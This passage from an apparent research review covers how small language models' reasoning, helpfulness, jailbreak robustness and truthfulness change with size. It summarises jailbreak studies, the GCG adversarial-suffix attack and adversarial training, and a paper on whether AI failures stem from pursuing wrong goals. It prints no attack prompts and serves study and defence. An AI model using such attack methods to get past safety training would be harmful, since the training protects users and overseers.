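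The same equation fitted four instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with $R^2$ above 0.99. This fit is probably less impressive than it sounds, because each size has its own $E(N)$, which accounts for much of the difference in scores. The constants also differed from those for Qwen. With Llama's $K_{\max} = 0.089$ and $N_0 = 11.3$ billion, doubling compute cuts the 70B model's failures by about 5 percent, compared with 7 percent for the instruction-tuned 72B Qwen model. Researchers would have to fit the constants again for each new family.

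Repetition can largely make up for a shortage of problems. For a fixed amount of training, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

The gains mostly stayed within mathematics. Scores improved on mathematics tests that were not part of the training, from GSM8K to the AIME, but hardly changed on programming (HumanEval) or graduate-level science questions (SuperGPQA). Some larger models, especially the 14B ones, got worse on logic puzzles.

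### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that it mainly makes a model favour solutions it could already produce. They found that base models match or beat their trained versions when both get many tries per problem. The usual measures are pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one try, and pass@16, the chance of solving it at least once in 16.

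This question is hard to settle with ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what their training text contained. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess instead. They trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written-out lines of possible moves, and finally with GRPO on puzzles, where a single wrong move earned a reward of 0.

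Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 throughout. Pass@16 rose for the 20-million-parameter model but barely changed for the larger ones. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 further. On easy chess puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

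They also link the score after reinforcement learning to the quality of the base model, because pretraining loss predicted that score. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. The longer the pretraining, the higher the model scored after reinforcement learning and the faster its scores rose.

### Learned answer format

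Some of the gain in small models comes from learning how to set out a solution. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning* (EMNLP 2025), Yang, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that already had strong mathematical training, on just ten worked examples at a time. The table shows the model's average score on five mathematics tests after training on each kind of example.

| Ten training examples | Average score |
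|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Worked solutions with right answers | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Worked solutions with the steps shuffled | 52.4 |
| Worked solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Solutions to different problems | 46.7 |
| Right answers without working | 8.3 |

Ten examples cannot teach a model much mathematics, and it made almost no difference whether their answers were right. The choice of examples hardly mattered either. Across five random sets, the score on 500 problems from MATH was 81.0 ± 0.6. The 26-point gain must therefore come mostly from ability the base model already had but did not show on the test. If a study compares a trained model only with its raw base model, this gain can look like new reasoning ability.

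Yang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the form of reasoning without acquiring the substance. But their last result suggests that writing out the steps still helps the model compute the answer. When the model learned to answer without any working, its average fell to 8.3, far below where it started.

The effect also depends on the model. Weaker models learned little from the ten examples, and stronger ones had less to gain. The 26-point gain therefore does not predict how much format would add in a general-purpose model with 1 billion parameters.

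### Low-budget training

Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026), in *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, tested reasoning training on a budget a student could afford. They trained five models of 0.6 to 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO for up to 24 hours on one graphics card, at about $7 each. To save memory they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains a pair of small matrices alongside them. They tried ranks of 8, 64 and 256, where a higher rank means larger matrices.

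The best result came from DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. At rank 256, its pass@1 rose from 28.9 to 40.0 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 17.7 to 28.1 percent on the 2025 AIME. Each contest has 30 problems, so it solved about three more on each. Its pass@16 on the 2024 contest rose less, from 62.5 to 70.0 percent. Khan and colleagues think the model was mostly adjusting to the reward rather than learning to reason better. Training capped answers at 3,584 tokens, so the model may also have learned to finish sooner.

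The other four models gained little on contest problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B had mixed results, and at rank 256 their scores on easier problems collapsed during training. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B improved on the easier problems, but their contest scores changed by at most 0.1 points on all nine measures. Such small differences are surprising for models whose answers had changed, and may point to an error in the evaluation.

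Khan and colleagues attribute Llama's lack of progress to a "cold start", in which random attempts almost never reach a first reward, so nearly every group of attempts is all wrong. They suggest a short round of fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning.

### Reasoning traces against ordinary answers

Developers usually train small reasoning models by distillation, which means training them on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites two comparisons that favour distillation. In DeepSeek's comparison, a distilled model averaged 71.6 on a set of tests, while a model trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 58.5. In Mistral's, which used a 24-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, with averages of 60.7 and 58.9.

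But reasoning traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers, so training on them costs far more. The same money could pay for training a larger model on ordinary answers. To compare the two options, Boizard and colleagues had one large Qwen3 model answer the same prompts with reasoning on and off. They trained separate Qwen2.5 students, at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on each set of answers and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The table shows average scores after training on 1.3 million general-purpose examples.

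| Student | Open-ended mathematics: ordinary | Open-ended mathematics: reasoning | General multiple choice: ordinary | General multiple choice: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 17.7 | 22.4 | 49.6 | 43.5 |
| 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.7 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| 3B | 39.9 | 55.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |
| 7B | 45.0 | 66.3 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 14B | 53.6 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 90.4 |

At equal size, students trained on reasoning traces nearly always outperform those trained on ordinary answers. On open-ended mathematics, a 3B reasoning student even beats a 14B student trained on ordinary answers. At equal compute, however, training on ordinary answers usually works better. A 7B student trained on ordinary answers scored about as well on open-ended mathematics as a 1.5B reasoning student, which took 1.6 times as much compute to train. On general multiple-choice questions, the 7B student was about as accurate as a 3B reasoning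 student, with a fifth of the training compute.

Reasoning traces are worth the extra compute mainly on open-ended tasks, in students of 7 billion parameters or more. Boizard and colleagues are inconsistent about training compute. They first report that no reasoning student matched an ordinary one trained with equal compute, but later report that reasoning students from 7B upward did so on open-ended tasks. The evidence on inference compute is clearer. On multiple-choice questions, the reasoning students were more accurate from 3B upward, but their answers were 10 to 15 times as long.

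Small student models waste much of that length. Wrong answers were about twice as long as right ones at 0.5B and 1.5 times as long at 14B, and the smaller models often restated the problem or pursued reasoning that led nowhere. Cutting answers off early saved compute but also lowered accuracy.

Memory can also be a constraint. A phone may have room for a 3B model but not a 14B one, and its owner may be willing to wait for a longer answer. Developers can also combine ordinary answers and reasoning traces in training. Training on ordinary answers first and reasoning traces for the last quarter gave most of the benefit on open-ended mathematics. When the researchers shuffled the two together, with 25 to 50 percent reasoning traces, students improved at mathematics and still gave short answers.

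### When long traces hurt small students

When training data is limited, the smallest models learn less from long reasoning traces than from short ones. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten models on long, reflective solutions to 7,500 MATH problems and, separately, on short solutions. Across five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 27.0 with long solutions and 34.2 with short ones. Short solutions were still 3 points better at 3B, but long ones were 2 points better at 7B and 14 points better at 32B. For Llama models, long solutions also became better between 3B and 8B parameters.

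These students learned something from either kind of solution, but *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models can score lower after training on long traces than before it. After 8,000 traces, Gemma 3 1B kept only about a quarter of its accuracy. Even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50 to 45 percent, though it recovered with more data and reached 66 percent after 32,000 traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to slightly exceed its original score. Qwen2.5-0.5B never regained its original 14 percent and was at 11 percent after 220,000 traces.

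Luo and colleagues think the models pick up the style of long reasoning before they can use it. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen models stopped to reconsider in about 75 percent of their answers, up from under 5 percent. On simple arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, the 7B model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy dropped by 30 percent. A longer answer has more steps that can go wrong, and a small model is less likely to catch its own mistakes.

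By contrast, Boizard and colleagues' 1.5B student gained almost 20 points on open-ended mathematics from reasoning traces. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference, since they used 1.3 million examples. When they trained on 300,000 mathematics examples instead, the 0.5B student did worse with traces than with ordinary answers on every group of tests. On open-ended general questions, it scored 8.2 with traces and 31.8 with ordinary answers.

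Training length also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen3 base models on about 20,000 long mathematics traces for eight passes. Scores on several tests outside mathematics fell and then recovered, so a study that stops after one pass can make the traces look worse than they are. The 14B model improved from 37.5 to 55.1 percent in programming and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent in graduate-level science, which is much better transfer than Tan and colleagues saw from reinforcement learning. However, the same training weakened its refusals of harmful requests. The 1.7B model, with the same data and schedule, gained almost nothing or got worse on every test.

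Training on short solutions can also hurt the smallest models' performance. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on one to two thousand problems. The teacher models ranged from long reasoners to models that answer briefly. The students scored lower than before training in 41 of 54 settings, including six of the nine with the briefest teacher. Removing roughly half or more of the weight changes from training mostly stopped the students from writing long, hesitant solutions, but it never raised average accuracy above its level before training.

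Training on a mix of long and short solutions can help models of around 3 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 43.4 with short solutions alone. For smaller models, the best results came from training on many long traces, followed by reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues found that a 0.5B model performed worse after training on 128,000 traces, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then raised it 13 percent above the baseline without traces. Models that started GRPO after only 8,000 traces stayed below that baseline throughout.

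## How do alignment scores change with size?

Larger models usually give more helpful answers than smaller ones in the same family. They also tend to resist harmful requests better, but mostly after safety training, and differences in that training can matter more than a tenfold difference in size. As models grow, their remaining mistakes on easy questions become more consistent, while those on the hardest questions become, if anything, more random.

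### Helpfulness and reward models

Anthropic made the first measurements over a wide range of sizes when Askell and colleagues tested seven models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on their pairs of better and worse replies. Larger models picked the better reply somewhat more often, even without alignment training. Adding the prompt of example conversations raised the scores and made them rise faster with size. This was true even for harmlessness, although none of the examples showed an assistant refusing a harmful request. Some of the rise with size is probably due to greater knowledge rather than better behaviour.

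Askell and colleagues also collected about 6,000 human judgments of live conversations with the prompted models. Elo scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. The researchers doubted that the two largest models were equally good and blamed the raters, who had only brief instructions and an incentive to finish quickly.

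Reward models also improve with size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained them at the same seven sizes on about 140,000 human comparisons. Their accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred rose roughly in line with the logarithms of model size and the amount of data. The trend was less regular for comparisons of summaries. On Askell's pairs, the reward models reached 86 percent accuracy, above the 75 percent that another group had reported for people. Their most confident mistakes were about honesty, where they scored polished but misleading answers above admissions of ignorance. The training labels were noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the paid raters only about 63 percent of the time.

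Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance on the other, because the more helpful reply to a harmful request is often the more harmful one. Larger reward models trained on both did better on both, and their performance depended less on the proportions of the two kinds of data. When the team then trained language models with RLHF, the larger ones improved on TruthfulQA, while small ones lost general ability.

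### The Pythia reproduction

Anthropic's results came from private models. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of size on open models by repeating a 2020 OpenAI experiment on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 117,000 human-written summaries, then trained a reward model on about 93,000 comparisons, and finally applied reinforcement learning with PPO. They ran everything with four random seeds. Every model size used the same learning rate, so the larger models did not benefit from more careful tuning.

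The table shows how often the reward models agreed with human raters on Reddit posts and on news articles, which they had not seen in training. The last column shows how often the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5, the model that later judged the finished summaries. All values are percentages.

| Reward model | Human raters, Reddit | Human raters, news | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8 | 62.7 | about 40 |
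| 2.8B | 66.9 | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| 6.9B | 68.9 | 68.6 | 76.7 |

On Reddit posts, accuracy rose by about 2.8 points per doubling between the first two sizes and 1.5 points between the last two. Three sizes are too few to tell whether the slowdown is real. DPO models can also rank answers by the probabilities they assign, but they were less accurate than the separate reward models at all three sizes.

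The finished models' win rates against the human-written summaries also rose with size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B model won nearly 80 percent of the time. Both the 2.8B and the 6.9B models outperformed a 1.3B model that OpenAI released from its original experiment.

Two of the four 1B runs failed even though their reward kept rising. They moved far from the starting model, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and began to write sentences without spaces. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. A team that ran only one seed could have concluded either that RLHF works at 1 billion parameters or that it ruins the model.

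These win rates are limited evidence because GPT-3.5 was the judge, and its choices probably differed from people's on many pairs. GPT-3.5's choices matched the 1B reward model's less than half the time, while human raters' choices matched the reward model's 63 percent of the time. GPT-3.5 also favoured longer summaries, and RLHF made the models write longer ones. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, the RLHF models still beat the SFT models, so length doesn't explain the whole gain from RLHF. But they could not tell whether longer summaries were better or GPT-3.5 was biased toward length.

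### Why a weak model can look safe

Training can make a small model much more helpful without making it noticeably safer. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained Meta's OPT-350M on Anthropic's comparisons. After SFT and DPO, the share of helpful answers rose from 22 to 66 percent, while the share of harmless answers to harmful prompts rose from 42 to 44 percent. With DPO alone, the harmless share fell to 36 percent. Pant tested 50 prompts of each kind and used a reward model to grade the answers, with cutoffs chosen by hand. Only the gain in helpfulness is clear, because the changes in harmlessness amount to one more harmless answer after SFT and DPO and three fewer after DPO alone.

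Harmlessness is harder to compare across sizes because a model needs some ability to do harm. To give a usable answer to a dangerous question, it has to understand the question, know the facts and explain them coherently. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, require more ability because they may hide the request in a story, a code or a chain of instructions that a weak model can't follow. *JailMeter* (2026), which tested 11 kinds of jailbreak on Llama and GPT models, found that smaller models sometimes had lower attack success rates because their answers were off-topic or incoherent, so the judge did not count them as harmful.

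Keyword matching, a cruder way to judge responses, can produce the opposite error. It usually looks for stock refusal phrases, so it can count nonsense as a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0 percent of the time according to keyword matching, but 2.7 percent according to a language model with a stricter scoring guide. A small model that writes a lot of nonsense will therefore look dangerous under keyword matching and safe under the stricter guide.

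One remedy is to test only requests that the model refuses before the attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) does this so that a later failure reflects the attack rather than a lack of ability. However, this leaves out requests that a small model answers without any attack. Before any attack, Qwen2.5-0.5B refused only about 56 percent of the paper's harmful questions, while the 14B model refused 98 percent.

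Greater ability can also make a model without alignment training more harmful. When Askell and colleagues had their models continue snippets of web text, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, but toxicity fell with size when the models were given the prompt of example conversations. Larger models seem to be better at continuing in the manner the preceding text suggests.

### Jailbreak success by size

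In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) tested 12 models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters on 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. An automatic judge decided whether each reply complied with the request. Pal separately counted confused replies, which neither clearly refused nor clearly complied. The table shows the percentages for eight of the models. Google does not disclose the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

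| Model | Harmful answers, plain request | Harmful answers, jailbreak | Confused replies to jailbreaks | Harmful minus confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8 | 70.8 | 31.1 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.0 | 65.6 | 24.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.6 | 53.8 | 17.4 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.4 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 15.3 |
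| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8 | 25.4 | 9.2 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 8.8 |

Jailbreak success falls steeply with size in both the Qwen and Llama families. Testing with plain requests ranks the models in almost the same order but greatly understates the risk, because jailbreak templates multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 6 to 18, depending on the model. This multiplier was only slightly higher for small models, and the difference nearly disappeared when Pal assumed that the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies.

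Among small models, the effect of size is less certain than it appears from the raw numbers. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the percentages of harmful and confused replies add up to more than 100, so the judge must have counted some confused replies as harmful. The last column makes the largest possible correction by assuming that the judge counted all of them as harmful. This shrinks the gap between the 0.5B and 7B Qwen models from 20 points to less than 1, though both remain far above the 72B model.

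That remaining gap also coincides with a change in how Pal ran the models. The models under 8 billion parameters ran on a single graphics card at 4-bit precision, while the larger ones ran on commercial services, with different sampling settings and possibly extra filters. Pal did not run any model both ways in the main test, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of the setup. The judge also agreed less with a human checker on the models with the most harmful answers.

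Training probably explains the exceptions to the trend. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini gave harmful answers less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B, although it is only slightly larger. Mixtral-8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model with 47 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 41.0 percent of the time, compared with 25.4 percent for Phi. *JailMeter* also found that newer models within a family resisted jailbreaks better than older ones. All the models in Pal's test except the two Gemini 2.5 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current small models.

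Earlier studies that Pal cites show that the result depends heavily on the attack. HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark, found no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In a study of distilled DeepSeek models, an attack that searches for a harmful suffix succeeded about 33 percent of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55 percent at 32 billion. Pal used fixed templates and models much smaller than most in HarmBench. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured the computing power needed to attack Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computing power to attack, but they were not correspondingly harder to break.

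### Size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI studied robustness under more controlled conditions. They turned Pythia models of about 8 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion, into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or telling whether a film review is positive. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, and even the smallest models did well on most of these tasks before any attack. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text, using the model's gradients to help choose tokens that push it towards the wrong answer.

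Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against the attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI's account of its first results, also reports that chance differences between training runs could matter more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

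The chat versions of Qwen2.5, by contrast, became steadily harder to attack on harmful questions as their size increased. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models had safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety example.

Their experiments with adversarial training support that explanation. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts with the correct labels to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each round required more. Size is therefore most useful when attack examples are scarce, for instance when people have to write them by hand.

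Larger models also generalized better from the training. When the attackers moved their tokens from the end of the text to a point 90 percent of the way through, the large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was very robust when the tokens came at the beginning.

When the attacker and the defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker's success rate rose at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders of large enough models might eventually gain the advantage. Their prediction depends on a trend measured in spam classifiers of up to 12 billion parameters continuing at much larger sizes.

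### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A model that gives a bad answer once may give a good one when asked again. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how this inconsistency changes with size. They asked whether more capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. To find out, they split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts.

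For a multiple-choice question, let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the right option and a 0 for each of the others. Let $f$ be the model's answer on one attempt, written the same way, and $\bar f$ the average of its answers over many attempts. One version of the split is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|y-f\|^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\|y-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f-f\|^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

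where $\|\cdot\|^2$ adds up the squared differences and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error, over all questions $i$, that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} \;=\; \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variance, is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and approaches 1 if it is right on average but errs at random. Suppose two models each get 90 percent on a ten-question test. The first always misses the same question by choosing the same wrong option. Its total error is 2, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second misses each question one time in ten, always choosing the same wrong option for that question. Its total error is also 2, but 1.8 of that comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

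The main results use a version based on KL divergence, in which the bias is $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\bar f)$, the variance is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f\,\|\,f)]$, and $\bar f$ averages the logarithms of the probabilities. Hägele and colleagues found the same general pattern with both versions.

The researchers compared sizes within the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on MMLU and on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Each model answered every question at least 30 times, with varying example questions in the prompt. The researchers grouped the questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them, which they used as a stand-in for difficulty. All the Qwen3 sizes tended to reason longer, and to be wrong more often, on the same questions.

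Total error fell with model size in every difficulty group. On the easiest questions, error-incoherence fell too, so the larger models' few remaining mistakes were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy and did not hold for Llama 3 on MMLU. In the Qwen3 family, bias fell at about the same rate in every group, while variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones.

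A larger model can have higher error-incoherence without being more erratic overall. For example, if increasing a model's size cuts its squared bias from 0.6 to 0.2 and its variance from 0.4 to 0.3, its total error halves, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

Size also mattered less than the length of the reasoning. Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on questions that took them equally long, and it rose as their reasoning got longer. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As size increased, bias again fell faster than variance, meaning that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

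Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The comparisons by size only weakly support this, because a wrong answer on MMLU or GPQA usually reflects missing knowledge rather than a wrong goal. The researchers also assumed that the models' training had rewarded the right thing on these tests. They note that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve.

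The split is useful in practice because the two kinds of error need different remedies. When the researchers averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging repeated samples can therefore make an erratic model more reliable, but it can't correct errors the model makes every time.

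## Does truthfulness fall as small models grow more capable?

In several older families of base models, larger models scored lower on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Small models scored higher partly because they gave uninformative answers. In some newer families, scores don't fall with size, and preference training can raise them in large models. A 2026 paper puts the turning point for one family near 3.5 billion parameters, but its figures offer little support for this.

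### TruthfulQA scores by size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a false belief. One is about what happens if you smash a mirror. The answer from GPT-3 with 350 million parameters was that you smash a mirror, while the answer from the 175-billion-parameter version was that you get seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call the larger model's answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that is common in the training text. A model that predicts text better is therefore more likely to repeat it.

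Each written answer was graded on whether it was true and whether it was informative. Non-committal answers such as "No comment" counted as true. The table shows the percentages for GPT-3 and for GPT-Neo/J, an open family of similar design. The last column is the share of informative answers that were true.

| Model | True | Informative | True and informative | True, among informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
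| GPT-3 350M | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 | 20 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 | 22 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| GPT-3 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 43.6 | 54.3 | 10.3 | 19 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 37.9 | 74.5 | 16.2 | 22 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 40.0 | 78.9 | 21.9 | 28 |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.8 | 90.0 | 18.2 | 20 |

True answers became less common with size in both families, falling by almost 17 points from the smallest model to the largest. But when a model gave an informative answer, it was right about one time in five at nearly every size. The small models scored higher because many of their answers were uninformative.

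Evasive answers can't explain the whole decline, because scores also fell on a multiple-choice version, where the models don't write answers. This version measures how much probability each model gives to true and false reference answers. GPT-J 6B was 12 percent less truthful than GPT-Neo 125M by this measure, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

Imitation is a plausible cause. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better in every family. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, so odd wording was probably not the cause.

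The choice of questions exaggerated GPT-3's fall in truthfulness. The researchers tested draft questions on the 175-billion-parameter model, discarded those it reliably got right and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them on the model. On those 380, GPT-3's average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.378 at 350 million parameters to 0.258 at 6.7 billion, then rose slightly to 0.284 at 175 billion.

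### Declines that reverse

The researchers later added multiple-choice results for three newer families: Anthropic's models, DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT. In all three, scores rose again at the largest sizes, though slowly. The increase in Anthropic's models depended partly on training them to behave as if they had just read a prompt of helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Without that training, their scores declined with size, as GPT-3's had.

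Preference training has a similar effect. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores in their larger models, and that the gain grew with size. They had told raters that lying isn't helpful, which may explain some of the gain. Even so, they did not expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

Scores on other tests also fall and then recover as models grow. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran its eleven winning tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the tasks.

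| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect: was a bet wise, whatever its outcome? | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Memo Trap: end a famous quotation in a new way | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Negation QA: answer a question containing "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Redefine: use a symbol in a newly defined sense | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. In their explanation of Memo Trap, a very small model hasn't memorized the quotation, a medium one has memorized it and completes it, and a large one can follow the instruction to change it. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation. It would fit TruthfulQA, which they cite as an earlier U-shaped case, if the distractor there is repeating a popular belief.

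The largest model can still score poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On Memo Trap and Negation QA, the 540-billion-parameter model scored below the 1-billion one. The smallest PaLM model was trained on only 40 billion tokens of text, compared with 780 billion for the others, so the curves reflect data as well as size. They also depend on the prompt. When it included one solved example, the four tasks on which performance had kept falling with size showed U-shaped or flat curves instead.

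Performance can also improve with size and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports this pattern on a prompt injection task, in which text given to a model contains instructions it should ignore.

### A claimed crossover near 3.5 billion parameters

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, tries to find the size at which the decline ends. The paper covers 63 base models from 16 families and compares TruthfulQA with HellaSwag, the test of everyday reasoning. For two adjacent sizes in one family, with HellaSwag scores $H_1$ and $H_2$ and TruthfulQA scores $T_1$ and $T_2$, it defines the coupling as

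$$\gamma = \frac{T_2 - T_1}{H_2 - H_1}$$

If HellaSwag rises from 40 to 50 percent while TruthfulQA falls from 25 to 23, the coupling is −0.2. A positive value means that both scores rise together. Amin proposes that coupling grows with the logarithm of size,

$$\gamma(N) = \gamma_0 \log_{10}\frac{N}{N_c}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $\gamma_0$ sets the pace, and $N_c$ is the crossover, the size at which coupling changes from negative to positive. Both constants depend on how the developers trained the family.

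Across the eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the correlation between the two scores is −0.989. Amin puts Pythia's crossover at 3.5 billion parameters, with a 95 percent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion. The table shows the crossover for each of eight families, and the correlation within each family where the paper reports it.

| Family | Models | Claimed crossover | Correlation |
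|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 8 | 0.12B | −0.428 |
| Cerebras | 6 | 1.3B | −0.983 |
| GPT-Neo | 4 | 1.3B | −0.982 |
| BLOOM | 6 | 1.7B | −0.981 |
| Pythia | 8 | 3.5B | −0.989 |
| Falcon | 3 | 7B | not given |
| Phi | 4 | none | not given |
| Qwen3 | 5 | none | not given |

Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3 are exceptions, with positive coupling at every size tested. Amin credits their carefully selected training data and concludes that developers can avoid the decline. For Qwen, the main evidence is a comparison of the internal activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B. Amin acknowledges that the two generations differ in more than data, so this is not a controlled test.

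Amin calls negative coupling an "alignment tax", but all 63 models are base models, which have had no alignment training. The term here describes a trend across model sizes rather than a loss during training, and a model family could show either one without the other.

### Problems with the crossover

Pythia's correlation is evidence against a crossover at 3.5 billion parameters. It includes two models above that size, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. If TruthfulQA scores had risen noticeably between them, the correlation could hardly be so close to −1. The interval for the crossover also extends past the largest Pythia model, so the data are compatible with no crossover in the family.

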